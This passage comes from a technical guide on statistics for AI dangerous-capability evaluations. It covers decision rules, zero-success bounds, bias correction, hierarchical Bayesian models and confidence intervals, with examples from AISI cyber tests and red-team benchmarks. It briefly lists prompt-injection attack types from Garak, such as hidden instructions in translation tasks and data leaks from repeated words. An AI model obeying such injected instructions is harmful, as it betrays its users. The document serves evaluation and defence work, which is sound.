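
Industrial measurement has the same three rules. JCGM (2012), a guide from the international Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, calls them simple acceptance, guarded rejection and guarded acceptance.

**The point-estimate rule** places the burden of proof on neither side. JCGM also calls it "shared risk", because the producer and the user both accept the consequences of wrong decisions. The rule always gives a verdict and is easy to explain, but if the measured value is very close to the limit, either verdict has about a 50% chance of being wrong. JCGM notes that people who use this rule usually require a reasonably precise measurement first. In one of its examples, two standard errors may be at most a third of the permitted error. Similarly, keeping two standard errors within a third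 of a 20% success rate would take 144 trials.

**The lower-bound rule** puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is dangerous. In JCGM's example, police enforcing a 100 km/h limit with a radar whose standard error is 2% need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding. The case for applying this standard to AI is that false alarms do harm. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict evaluations can restrict useful models needlessly and make people less likely to trust a later, genuine warning. The rule's weakness is that it favours the developer when there are few trials. With 20 trials, it misses a model with a true rate of 40% in 42% of evaluations. If the threshold were 50%, a developer who ran only four trials could never fail, because even four successes out of four give a lower bound of 47%.

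The upper-bound rule requires whoever claims that the model is safe, usually the developer, to provide the evidence. Missing evidence counts against release, so developers have a reason to test more. That makes sense when a missed danger could be catastrophic and a false alarm would only cause delay. But many safe models fail when there are few trials. With 20 trials, a model with a true rate of 5% passes 36% of evaluations under the upper-bound rule and 98% under the point-estimate rule. With 50 trials, it passes 96% under the upper-bound rule.

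When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it followed the reasoning of the upper-bound rule without using its arithmetic. It describes the stronger safeguards it applied, called ASL-3, as precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg quote the company's statement at the time that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and ask how it reached that conclusion.

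Regulators can also switch from one bound to the other. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Unified Guidance* (2009) for groundwater monitoring uses the lower bound to establish that pollution has exceeded a legal standard. Once a clean-up is under way, the upper bound must fall below the standard before the site counts as clean. The agency warns that small samples can give intervals so wide that they include the standard even when the true level differs from it. It asks for at least four measurements per well, and preferably eight or more.

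An evaluator who reports both bounds can add a third category, "undecided". With a 20% threshold, this category would include one to seven successes in 20 trials, or zero to three successes in five trials.

### What zero successes rule out

Many dangerous-capability tests end with no successes. The textbook interval then has zero width, which makes the result look far more certain than it is. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning about this mistake to the medical statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

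An upper bound follows from asking how high the true rate could be without making the result very surprising. If the true rate is u, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − u)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for u gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − u)^n = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

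| Result | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 0 of 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 0 of 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 0 of 50 | 6% | 6% |
| 0 of 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

The rule of three is always slightly too high, and with fewer than about ten trials it is better to use the exact formula. (A two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% in each tail, which raises the bound for five trials to 52%.)

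These bounds mean that five trials can't exclude a true rate as high as 45%, not that the rate is probably that high. The upper bound is higher for an attacker's chance of at least one success over several attempts. After n trials with no successes, the upper bound on the chance of succeeding at least once in another n attempts is always 1 − (1 − u)^n = 1 − 0.05 = 95%. Five failed trials therefore can't rule out a 95% chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in five attempts.

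Testing several tasks reduces uncertainty about a model's average success rate, but not about its highest success rate on any one task. Suppose a model fails all five trials on each of 20 tasks. The 100 failures put an upper bound of 3% on its average success rate, even if the rates differ between tasks. But its success rate on any one task could still be as high as 45%, since only five of the trials test that task.

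*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack focused on industrial control systems. AISI doesn't state the number of attempts, but it made ten on its other simulation, "The Last Ones". If it also made ten on Cooling Tower, the failures were compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Some of the apparent improvement could be luck. If three successes fell at random among 20 attempts, all three would be in the second ten about 11% of the time.

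AISI also cautioned against reading the original failure as weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the simulation. It expected better results with a larger token budget. The upper bound applies only to the task and settings tested, so it doesn't address either point.

### Finding a lower bound without waiting for a success

Zero successes also leave the lower bound at zero, so ordinary sampling can't show that a rare danger exists until it happens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) offers a way around this limit for harmful text. In one of its examples, sampling answers to a single prompt produced no harmful ones at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

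A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the exact chance that the model will write it. Their method steers the model towards harmful answers, collects them, and adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to each one. The total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, because it includes only some of the harmful answers. The bound is still valid if the steering is poor, but it is less useful.

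The method requires access to the model's internals, covers one prompt at a time, and relies on a classifier or a person to identify harmful answers correctly. It can prove that a model is more dangerous than a given threshold, but not that the model is safe.

### How much a clean result can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result, meaning one with no harmful outputs, should change someone's beliefs. The answer depends on what the result is supposed to distinguish. Kaur compares an unacceptable harm rate, p, with an acceptable rate half as high. A clean result on n prompts has probability (1 − p)^n if the rate is unacceptable and (1 − p/2)^n if it is acceptable. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

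Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by the ratio Λ. A ratio of 0.5 halves the odds, and a ratio near 1 leaves them almost unchanged. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest change that a single result can produce within a given testing budget.

The table lists the number of prompts, all with clean results, that each standard of evidence requires.

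| Standard | Harm rate of 1% | Harm rate of 0.1% | Harm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Less than a 5% chance of a clean result at this harm rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The figure of 299 comes from solving the zero-success bound for the number of trials, since 299 failures with no successes give an upper bound of 1% on the success rate. The right standard depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, a result with no successes has to reduce the odds that it is unsafe from 1:1 to 1:100 before release is justified.

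Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can provide strong evidence about common harms. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for a clean result to cut the odds to a tenth at a harm rate of 1%. At 0.1%, a clean result multiplies the odds by only 0.77, and a model with that harm rate would produce one 59% of the time.

For rarer harms, no practical benchmark is large enough. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 trials, a result with no successes can't halve the odds once the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for any dangers this rare, but doesn't claim that any particular danger is.

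These numbers assume that the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. If it were a tenth, halving the odds at a harm rate of 1% would take 77 prompts instead of 138, and the boundary would fall to about 0.8 in 100,000. Cyber evaluations often have few trials, so under the same formula a result of no successes is only weak evidence. If the success rate is either 20% or 10%, no successes in five trials cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.8, and no successes in ten cut them by a factor of 3.2.

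Kaur's results rest on two main assumptions:

- **Independent trials.** Benchmarks often contain many variants of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones.
- **A fixed scoring rule.** The harm rate depends on what the grader counts as harmful. A stricter grader who also flags borderline answers will find a higher rate, which may bring a rare harm within reach of a benchmark.

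A clean result also says nothing about requests unlike those in the test, unless the evaluator can justify a link between the two.

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign would instead break a safe model 85% of the time, even five failures in a row would cut the odds slightly less than that. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a test informative. Kaur stresses that a campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the attacker learns from each reply. Evaluators also need to try the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, or they can't tell how strong the evidence from a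 failure is.

### Certification with Hoeffding's inequality

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes turning the upper-bound rule into a formal certificate for high-risk AI systems. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions the certificate covers. The developer then tests the system on random variations of its inputs and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if and only if the bound is no higher than the limit. This separates the political choice of a limit from the technical work of checking whether a system meets it, and puts the burden of proof on the developer.

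The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true value. At 95% confidence, it gives

upper bound = observed rate + √(3.0/(2n))

where 3.0 is the approximate value of −ln 0.05. The added margin is the same whether the observed rate is 0% or 50%, although the results vary much less when failures are rare. With no failures in 50 trials, the Hoeffding bound is 17%, compared with 6% for the exact bound. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% takes 14,979 trials without a failure instead of 299.

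Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding bounds are "notoriously conservative", and that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. This is a decisive objection to using the bounds for trials scored as success or failure, because the exact binomial bound gives the same 95% guarantee with about a fiftieth of the trials. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for partial-credit scores, where the exact binomial bound doesn't apply.

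Even with a tighter bound, the strictest limits would be impractical to certify. Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic braking system and an aviation limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. If each hour counts as one trial, certifying that limit at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion failure-free trials with Hoeffding's inequality and 4.6 billion with the exact bound. The certificate would also cover only random variation in the inputs. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, which are the main concern in tests of a model's safeguards.

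## Reducing the bias, and what it costs

Counting formulas remove the bias from pass@k and pass^k entirely, and fresh trials remove the winner's curse from a worst-case score. For harmonic means, geometric means and most other nonlinear rules, evaluators have to use general methods that only reduce the bias. Some of these methods make the score noisier, and the others require an assumption about which success rates are plausible.

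The root mean squared error measures how far a single estimate typically falls from the truth. It is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

In the running example, the strong component has a known rate of 0.9, and the weak component has a true rate of 0.1 and is tested in five trials. The true harmonic mean is 0.18. Suppose one trial succeeds, so the observed rate is 0.2 and the plug-in score is 0.327. Three methods estimate the bias of such a score and subtract it.

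The second-order correction uses the approximate bias formula, ½ × f″(p) × p(1 − p)/n, with the observed rate in place of the true one. At a rate of 0.2, the curvature of the harmonic mean is −2.43, so the estimated bias is ½ × (−2.43) × 0.16/5 = −0.039. Subtracting this raises the score to 0.366.

The jackknife needs no calculus. The evaluator recalculates the score five times, leaving out a different trial each time. Leaving out any of the four failures gives an observed rate of 1/4 and a score of 0.391, and leaving out the success gives a score of 0. These five scores average 0.313, which is 0.014 lower than the score from all five trials. If the bias is proportional to 1/n, it is a/4 with four trials and a/5 with five, where a is an unknown constant. The difference is a/20, a quarter of the five-trial bias. The five-trial bias is therefore about four times −0.014, or −0.057, and the corrected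 score is 0.384. In general,

jackknife score = n × (score from all trials) − (n − 1) × (average leave-one-out score)

Bootstrap bias correction treats the observed rate as the true one and simulates new evaluations, usually by drawing thousands of sets of five trials, with replacement, from the original five. If the true rate were 0.2, the plug-in score would average 0.290, which is 0.037 too low. Adding 0.037 to the observed score gives a corrected score of 0.364.

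For p², the chance of succeeding twice in a row, the bias is exactly proportional to 1/n, so the jackknife removes all of it and agrees with the counting formula. For a threshold rule, the jackknife can give a nonsensical score. If the threshold is 20% and one of five trials succeeds, the plug-in score is 1 ("crossed"), but the jackknife score is 1.8.

### Pseudo-counts and posterior means

Evaluators can also add imaginary trials to the data. With s imaginary successes and f imaginary failures, the estimated success rate is

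(successes + s)/(trials + s + f)

Adding one success and one failure turns zero successes in five trials into an estimate of 1/7, or 0.143. This is also the mean of the posterior, the distribution that a Bayesian analysis assigns to the rate given the data, under a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that track how reliable their skills are, notes that the estimate varies less from sample to sample but moves towards the prior, and is not guaranteed to be better. In the running example, the estimated weak rate averages 0.214, more than twice the true rate.

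Putting that single estimate into the harmonic mean gives the score of the posterior mean. A fuller method calculates the posterior mean of the score, which averages the harmonic mean over all possible weak rates, weighted by the posterior.

The table lists what each method reports for all six possible results. The last two columns use a uniform prior.

| Successes | Probability | Plug-in | Second-order | Jackknife | Bootstrap | Pseudo-counts | Posterior mean of score |
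|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.247 | 0.227 |
| 1 | 32.8% | 0.327 | 0.366 | 0.384 | 0.364 | 0.434 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 0.554 | 0.589 | 0.600 | 0.591 | 0.581 | 0.559 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.720 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.745 | 0.699 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.045% | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.796 | 0.786 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.878 | 0.873 |

Weighting each result by its probability gives the bias and standard error of each method. The last column is for an evaluator who averages the scores of 100 such tasks.

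| Method | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error, one task | Root mean squared error, average of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | −0.026 | 0.196 | 0.197 | 0.033 |
| Second-order correction | −0.010 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.024 |
| Jackknife | −0.004 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.022 |
| Bootstrap correction | −0.011 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.024 |
| Pseudo-counts, one success and one failure | +0.156 | 0.116 | 0.194 | 0.157 |
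| Pseudo-counts, half a success and half a failure | +0.086 | 0.146 | 0.169 | 0.087 |
| Posterior mean of score, uniform prior | +0.135 | 0.114 | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| Posterior mean of score, prior averaging 0.1 | −0.011 | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.013 |

For a single task, all three subtraction methods make the typical error larger. The jackknife removes 86% of the bias but raises the root mean squared error by 12%. *On the Effect of Bias Estimation on Coverage Accuracy in Nonparametric Inference* (2015) likewise argues that any bias correction adds variability when estimating the shape of a distribution, and that an analyst who ignores this added variability will overstate the precision of the result.

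When the evaluator averages over tasks like these, the second-order and bootstrap corrections beat the plug-in score with 13 or more tasks, and the jackknife beats it with 16 or more.

The uniform prior, by contrast, makes the estimated score for a single task slightly more accurate, but replaces a small downward bias with an upward one about five times as large. With as few as two tasks, the plug-in average is the better estimate. The problem gets worse at low true success rates, which dangerous capabilities often have. If the weak rate were 0.01, the true score would be 0.02 and the posterior mean would average 0.24. If the weak rate were 0.5, the uniform prior would cut the typical error by 29% and leave the bias almost unchanged.

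The prior in the last row of the table is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9. Its mean happens to equal the true rate, so the good result only shows what a well-chosen prior could achieve.

### Why resampling cannot repair an observed zero

When all five trials fail, every leave-one-out sample and every bootstrap sample contains only failures. The jackknife and the bootstrap therefore both estimate a bias of zero and leave the score at zero. The second-order correction does the same for the harmonic mean, because the estimated variance, p̂(1 − p̂)/n, is zero.

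This also explains why the corrections add noise. If the score is zero in 59% of evaluations, it has to average 0.44 in the rest for the overall average to be the correct 0.18. The corrections move the average towards 0.44 by raising scores that are already too high. For instance, the jackknife raises the score after one success from 0.327 to 0.384.

The geometric mean suffers more because it rises infinitely steeply from zero. The true score in the running example is 0.30.

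| Method | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | −0.111 | 0.233 | 0.258 |
| Jackknife | −0.050 | 0.301 | 0.305 |
| Bootstrap correction | −0.080 | 0.267 | 0.278 |
| Posterior mean of score, uniform prior | +0.101 | 0.099 | 0.141 |

The second-order correction is missing because it grows without bound as the observed rate approaches zero. Even the jackknife leaves almost half of the bias. The uniform prior nearly halves the typical error for a single task, but it would make a large benchmark's score too high by about as much as it would otherwise be too low.

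Theoretical results confirm that such scores are hard to correct. *Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) analyzes the three subtraction methods for success-or-failure trials. For sufficiently smooth rules, one round of correction reduces the bias from order 1/n to order 1/n². For a square root, the largest bias over all possible success rates shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and neither the jackknife nor a few rounds of bootstrap correction makes it shrink faster.

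Repeating the bootstrap correction too many times can make the bias much worse. Jiao and colleagues tested it on the distance between p and 0.5, with 20 trials. The largest bias fell for about 2,000 rounds, then began to rise. In the limit it reaches about 47.6, although the distance itself never exceeds 0.5. They also show that the ordinary jackknife, which leaves out one trial at a time, can have an enormous variance for badly behaved rules. Leaving out a fixed share of the trials is safer.

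### The score of the averages is not the average of the score

Putting the posterior mean of each success rate into a curved rule gives a different answer from averaging the score over the posterior, and the difference can be very large. This again follows from Jensen's inequality, applied this time to uncertainty about the true rate.

The next table assumes no successes in five trials and a uniform prior. For the minimum and maximum, there are ten tasks with five failures each.

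| Score | Score of the posterior means | Posterior mean of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean with a known 0.9 | 0.247 | 0.227 |
| pass@5 | 0.537 | 0.455 |
| Threshold at 20% (1 if crossed) | 0 | 0.262 |
| Minimum of ten tasks | 0.143 | 0.016 |
| Maximum of ten tasks | 0.143 | 0.374 |

For the threshold, the first method gives "not crossed", while the second gives a 26% probability that the true rate is above the line. The second method gives the correct Bayesian answer for all five scores. It also has the lowest average squared error of any estimate, provided the true rates follow the prior.

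*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for the minimum success rate, the mean success rate and the number of prompts with a success rate above a threshold. Each prompt has its own beta posterior. For rules without a convenient formula, the method draws one success rate per prompt from these posteriors, calculates the score and repeats the process many times. The average score is the posterior mean, and the spread of the scores gives a credible interval. The paper applies the method to GPT-4o-mini's refusals of 100 harmful requests, to 15 simulated household tasks and 27 web-research questions for AI agents, and to a comparison of two chatbots.

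Kher and colleagues treat the prompts as independent, which they call a practical starting point. This choice matters a great deal when there are few trials. In the table, ten attacks have each failed five times out of five, yet the expected success rate of the best one is 37%, because the calculation uses each attack's failures only to estimate that attack's success rate. If all ten attacks shared one success rate, its posterior mean after the 50 failures would be 1.9%. Neither assumption is realistic for most sets of attacks.

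### Borrowing information from similar tasks

Hierarchical models fall between these extremes. They assume that each task has its own success rate and that these rates follow a common distribution, whose shape is estimated from the data. If most tasks have low success rates, the model estimates a low rate for a task with little data.

If the common distribution is a beta distribution with parameters α and β, its mean is α/(α + β), and the estimate for a task with c successes in n trials is (α + c)/(α + β + n). This estimate is a weighted average of the task's observed rate and the distribution's mean, with a weight of n/(n + α + β) on the observed rate. The shift from the observed rate towards the mean is called shrinkage. It is strong when tasks have similar rates, because the fitted α + β is then large, and weak when the rates vary widely, because α + β is then small.

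Kazdan and colleagues fit the same kind of curve to predict pass@k. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits one to predict the success of repeated attacks, using a few attempts on each harmful request. According to the paper, all of its predictions may change if the distribution of requests changes.

Information can also come from other AI systems. *HSPR* (2026) predicts a coding agent's score on a whole benchmark from a small share of the tasks, typically 5% to 20%, using patterns in how earlier agents performed. The accuracy of such predictions depends on how closely the new agent follows those patterns. An earlier method tested in the paper had an average error of 1.0 percentage point on one set of SWE-bench tasks and 7.7 on another.

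### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a general tool for hierarchical analysis, built by staff of the UK AI Security Institute. The paper recommends the tool particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points and demonstrates it on three cases.

The first two cases use 8,025 questions from two coding and two reasoning benchmarks, each answered once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Pooling all the answers gives an overall score of about 78%, because there were more than five times as many reasoning questions as coding questions. HiBayES puts the overall score midway between the two domain scores. This reflects a choice to weight the domains equally, which a simple average of the two scores would also do. In the second case, which compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, HiBayES and conventional tests showed similar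 differences.

The third case is closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Four models attempted GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten runs per task and setting, or 11,650 runs in total. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model fitted this pattern poorly because it gave tasks of the same difficulty similar success rates. A beta-binomial model, which lets each task's rate vary much more freely, fitted better, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for agent evaluations. Its estimates indicated that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

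These cases show that the tool can describe uneven data well. They don't test whether it recovers the right answer from a few trials, because the first two have hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark and the true success rates aren't known in any of them.

### A Bayesian model for prompt-injection tests

*Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling* (Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness in attack data. Test sets often contain many near-copies of the same prompt, so an average over prompts gives too much weight to the repeated ones.

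Their model converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar prompts into clusters. It treats the number of clusters as unknown and averages over the possibilities. All prompts in a cluster share one success rate, which has a uniform prior. The attack's overall success rate is the unweighted average of the cluster rates.

The team used four attacks from Garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. The attacks try to make a model produce control codes that disrupt other software, leak text when told to repeat a word forever, follow instructions hidden in a translation task, or recommend JavaScript packages that don't exist. The team gave each model every prompt 25 times.

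To check the method, the team hid some of the prompts and predicted their results for two models with 2.8 billion parameters. Clustering gave better predictions in all eight combinations of model and attack. The log predictive score, which is better when closer to zero, improved from −567.3 to −96.8 in the best case and from −74.9 to −48.1 in the worst. But the team compared clustering only with a model that gave every prompt the same success rate, which is easy to beat. A baseline that gave each prompt its own rate and partially pooled those rates would have been a harder test.

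Llewellyn and colleagues then compared nine models to find out whether Transformers, the standard design for language models, are more vulnerable than a newer design called Mamba. Several apparent differences became less certain once they accounted for random variation. Among models with the same training data, Transformers were generally more vulnerable to the repeated-word attack and more resistant to the translation and package attacks, although one Transformer was an exception each time.

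With 25 runs per prompt, the uniform prior adds little bias. A cluster containing a single prompt with no successes gets an estimated rate of 3.7%, compared with 14.3% if the prompt is run only five times. Clustering poses a more serious risk for safety work because it hides strong prompts. If one prompt succeeds half of the time and nine similar ones never do, their shared rate would be about 5%.

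### When shrinkage hides the dangerous task

The same problem affects partial pooling. Suppose a model succeeds in four of five trials on one task and rarely on the others, and the fitted distribution has parameters 1 and 9. Pooling lowers the estimated success rate on that task from 80% to 33%. If the true rate were 50%, its harmonic mean with the strong component would be 0.64, but the posterior mean of that score would average 0.35 over repeated sets of five trials. Even five successes in five trials would give a posterior mean of only 0.54.

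A good argument for shrinking such results is that doing so corrects for the winner's curse without a separate set of trials. If the fitted distribution is right, tasks with four successes in five trials have an average true success rate of 33%. But a safety decision may depend on a single task, whose true rate could be higher than this average.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. A beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9 also has a mean of 0.1, but puts most tasks near 0 and a few near 1, which resembles the GAIA results. It shrinks the same 80% only to 68%. An evaluator who assumes one peak when the data have two will systematically understate success rates on the most dangerous tasks. The evaluator can reduce this risk by checking the fit, publishing unpooled results next to the pooled ones, and running more trials on any task whose estimate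 changes a lot after shrinkage. With 40 successes in 50 trials, even the distribution with parameters 1 and 9 gives an estimate of 68%.

### The case for posterior estimates

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should replace both pass@k and plain averages with posterior estimates. With a uniform prior, the estimate for each question is (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), and a formula gives the uncertainty of the average without simulation. The method also handles partial credit, so an evaluator could give different weights to a crash, control of a register and a full exploit.

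Their main evidence concerns rankings. They ran language models 80 times on each question from four mathematics competitions, then measured how many trials each method needed before its ranking of 11 models settled into the order found with all 80. On two of the competitions, the posterior estimate needed 44 and 27 trials on average, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of pass@k. On a third, no method's ranking reliably settled within 80 trials.

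The comparison favours the posterior estimate because the reference ranking uses average success, and pass@k can correctly rank models in a different order. Hariri and colleagues also prove that, with a uniform prior, their estimate always ranks models in the same order as the plain average. The results are therefore a good argument for ranking by average success when that is what matters, but they don't show that the posterior estimate ranks better than the average. The posterior estimate does add a measure of uncertainty, which can show that a difference in rank means little. In a simulation with 30 questions, it took about 199 trials per question to have a 95% chance of correctly ranking two models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%.

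The uniform prior is a problem for dangerous capabilities because it distorts scores even when it preserves the ranking of models. It moves every model's score towards 50% by the same rule. If a model has a true success rate of 10% on each of 100 tasks and the evaluator runs five trials per task, the posterior estimate averages 21%. A typical 95% credible interval would run from about 19% to 24% and exclude the true rate.

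### How much depends on the prior

Luettgau and colleagues defend Bayesian methods against the objection that the choice of prior is subjective. They argue that an explicit prior lets other researchers see and challenge the assumption, that evaluators usually know something about what to expect, and that treating every success rate as equally likely is often unreasonable. They recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis to check that it gives believable results.

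This is a good defence of stating a prior, but the answer still depends on which prior is chosen. Suppose a model fails all five trials of a task, and the evaluator wants the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A uniform prior gives 94%, a beta prior with parameters 1 and 9 gives 88%, and one with parameters 0.1 and 0.9 gives 26%. Five failures are too few to show which prior is right, so an evaluator should publish the result under several.

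Default priors need the same care. In the HiBayES examples, the prior for overall performance is centred on a success rate of 50%, and its main term puts 95% of the probability between about 12% and 88%. This prior suits ordinary benchmarks, but an evaluator who expects success rates near 1% should choose a lower centre.

A prior can also come from the results of an earlier version of the same model. Hariri and colleagues simulated this with eight models and slightly altered successors. Using a few of the old trials improved the ranking when there were very few new ones. Using 16 old trials per question also helped at first, but once more new trials were available, the ranking was worse than with a uniform prior. The risk is greater for dangerous capabilities, because a new model may have gained the ability its predecessor lacked, and a prior built from the old model's failures would make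 that harder to see.

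## Building an interval for an aggregate score

Even after correcting an aggregate score for bias, an evaluator needs an interval to show how far the score could be from the truth. To build one, the evaluator finds an interval for each success rate, then carries the uncertainty through the combining rule. Methods that work well with hundreds of trials can fail at either step when there are only five.

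### Four intervals for one success rate

Suppose a model succeeds c times in n trials. Evaluators usually choose one of four 95% intervals for the true success rate:

- **Normal approximation.** This is the textbook interval of 1.96 estimated standard errors either side of the observed rate, also called the Wald interval.
- **Wilson.** This interval contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p itself instead of from the observed rate.
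- **Exact, or Clopper-Pearson.** This interval leaves out a rate only if it would give a result as high as the observed one, or as low, less than 2.5% of the time. Its coverage is never below 95%.
- **Bayesian.** With a uniform prior, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c + 1. The credible interval cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end.

Solving Wilson's condition for p gives a simple formula, where z = 1.96:

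(c + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(c(n − c)/n + z²/4)

The table shows the four intervals for five trials.

| Successes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% | 0% to 52% | 0.4% to 46% |
| 1 | −15% to 55% | 4% to 62% | 0.5% to 72% | 4% to 64% |
| 2 | −3% to 83% | 12% to 77% | 5% to 85% | 12% to 78% |
| Coverage if the true rate is 10% | 40% | 92% | 99% | 92% |

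A normal-approximation interval has zero width whenever every trial has the same outcome, even if there are 5,000 trials. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports both zero-width intervals and intervals extending below 0% or above 100% on a real tool-use test with 20 questions. In the paper's simulations, 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.

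Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and consider the exact interval needlessly wide. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (Kahouadji, 2025) compared methods for every sample size from 1 to 1,000. The best 95% interval came from adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data and then using the normal formula.

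Overall comparisons like these can hide poor coverage at particular rates, including the low rates that matter for dangerous capabilities. With five trials and a true rate just under 3.6%, the Wilson interval's coverage is only 83%, because a single success puts its lower end above the true rate. The Bayesian interval never contains a true rate below 0.4%, because its lower end is 0.4% even after five failures. After no successes, it is better to start the credible interval at zero and leave out the top 5% of the posterior, which gives 0% to 39%. The exact interval is wider but avoids both problems, so it is the easiest to defend when a decision depends on one rate.

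The exact interval for a single success rate keeps its guarantee for any number of independent trials, although some statisticians would give no interval for only a few trials. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. A minimum like this is sensible for automatic comparisons between systems, but it is stricter than necessary for a single success rate.

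### Did Claude Mythos Preview improve?

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how uncertain a result from ten runs is. In April 2026, AISI reported that the model had completed "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

| Version | Completed | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
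| Earlier | 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |

The success rate doubled, but the intervals overlap heavily. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a clear difference, so it is better to compare the two rates directly. For instance, with 2 and 8 completions out of 10, the exact intervals would overlap (3% to 56% and 44% to 97%), although chance would rarely produce such a large gap.

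Fisher's exact test takes the total of nine completions in 20 attempts as fixed and calculates the probability that chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly between two equally capable versions. This probability, the p-value, is 0.37, so a gap this large would not be unusual even if the newer version were no better.

This doesn't show that the two versions are equally capable. If their true rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts each would give a p-value below 0.05 only 12% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also note that Fisher's test is too conservative with small samples, and they prefer a Bayesian comparison. With uniform priors, the probability that the newer version has the higher success rate is 90%. The 95% credible interval for the change runs from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 60.

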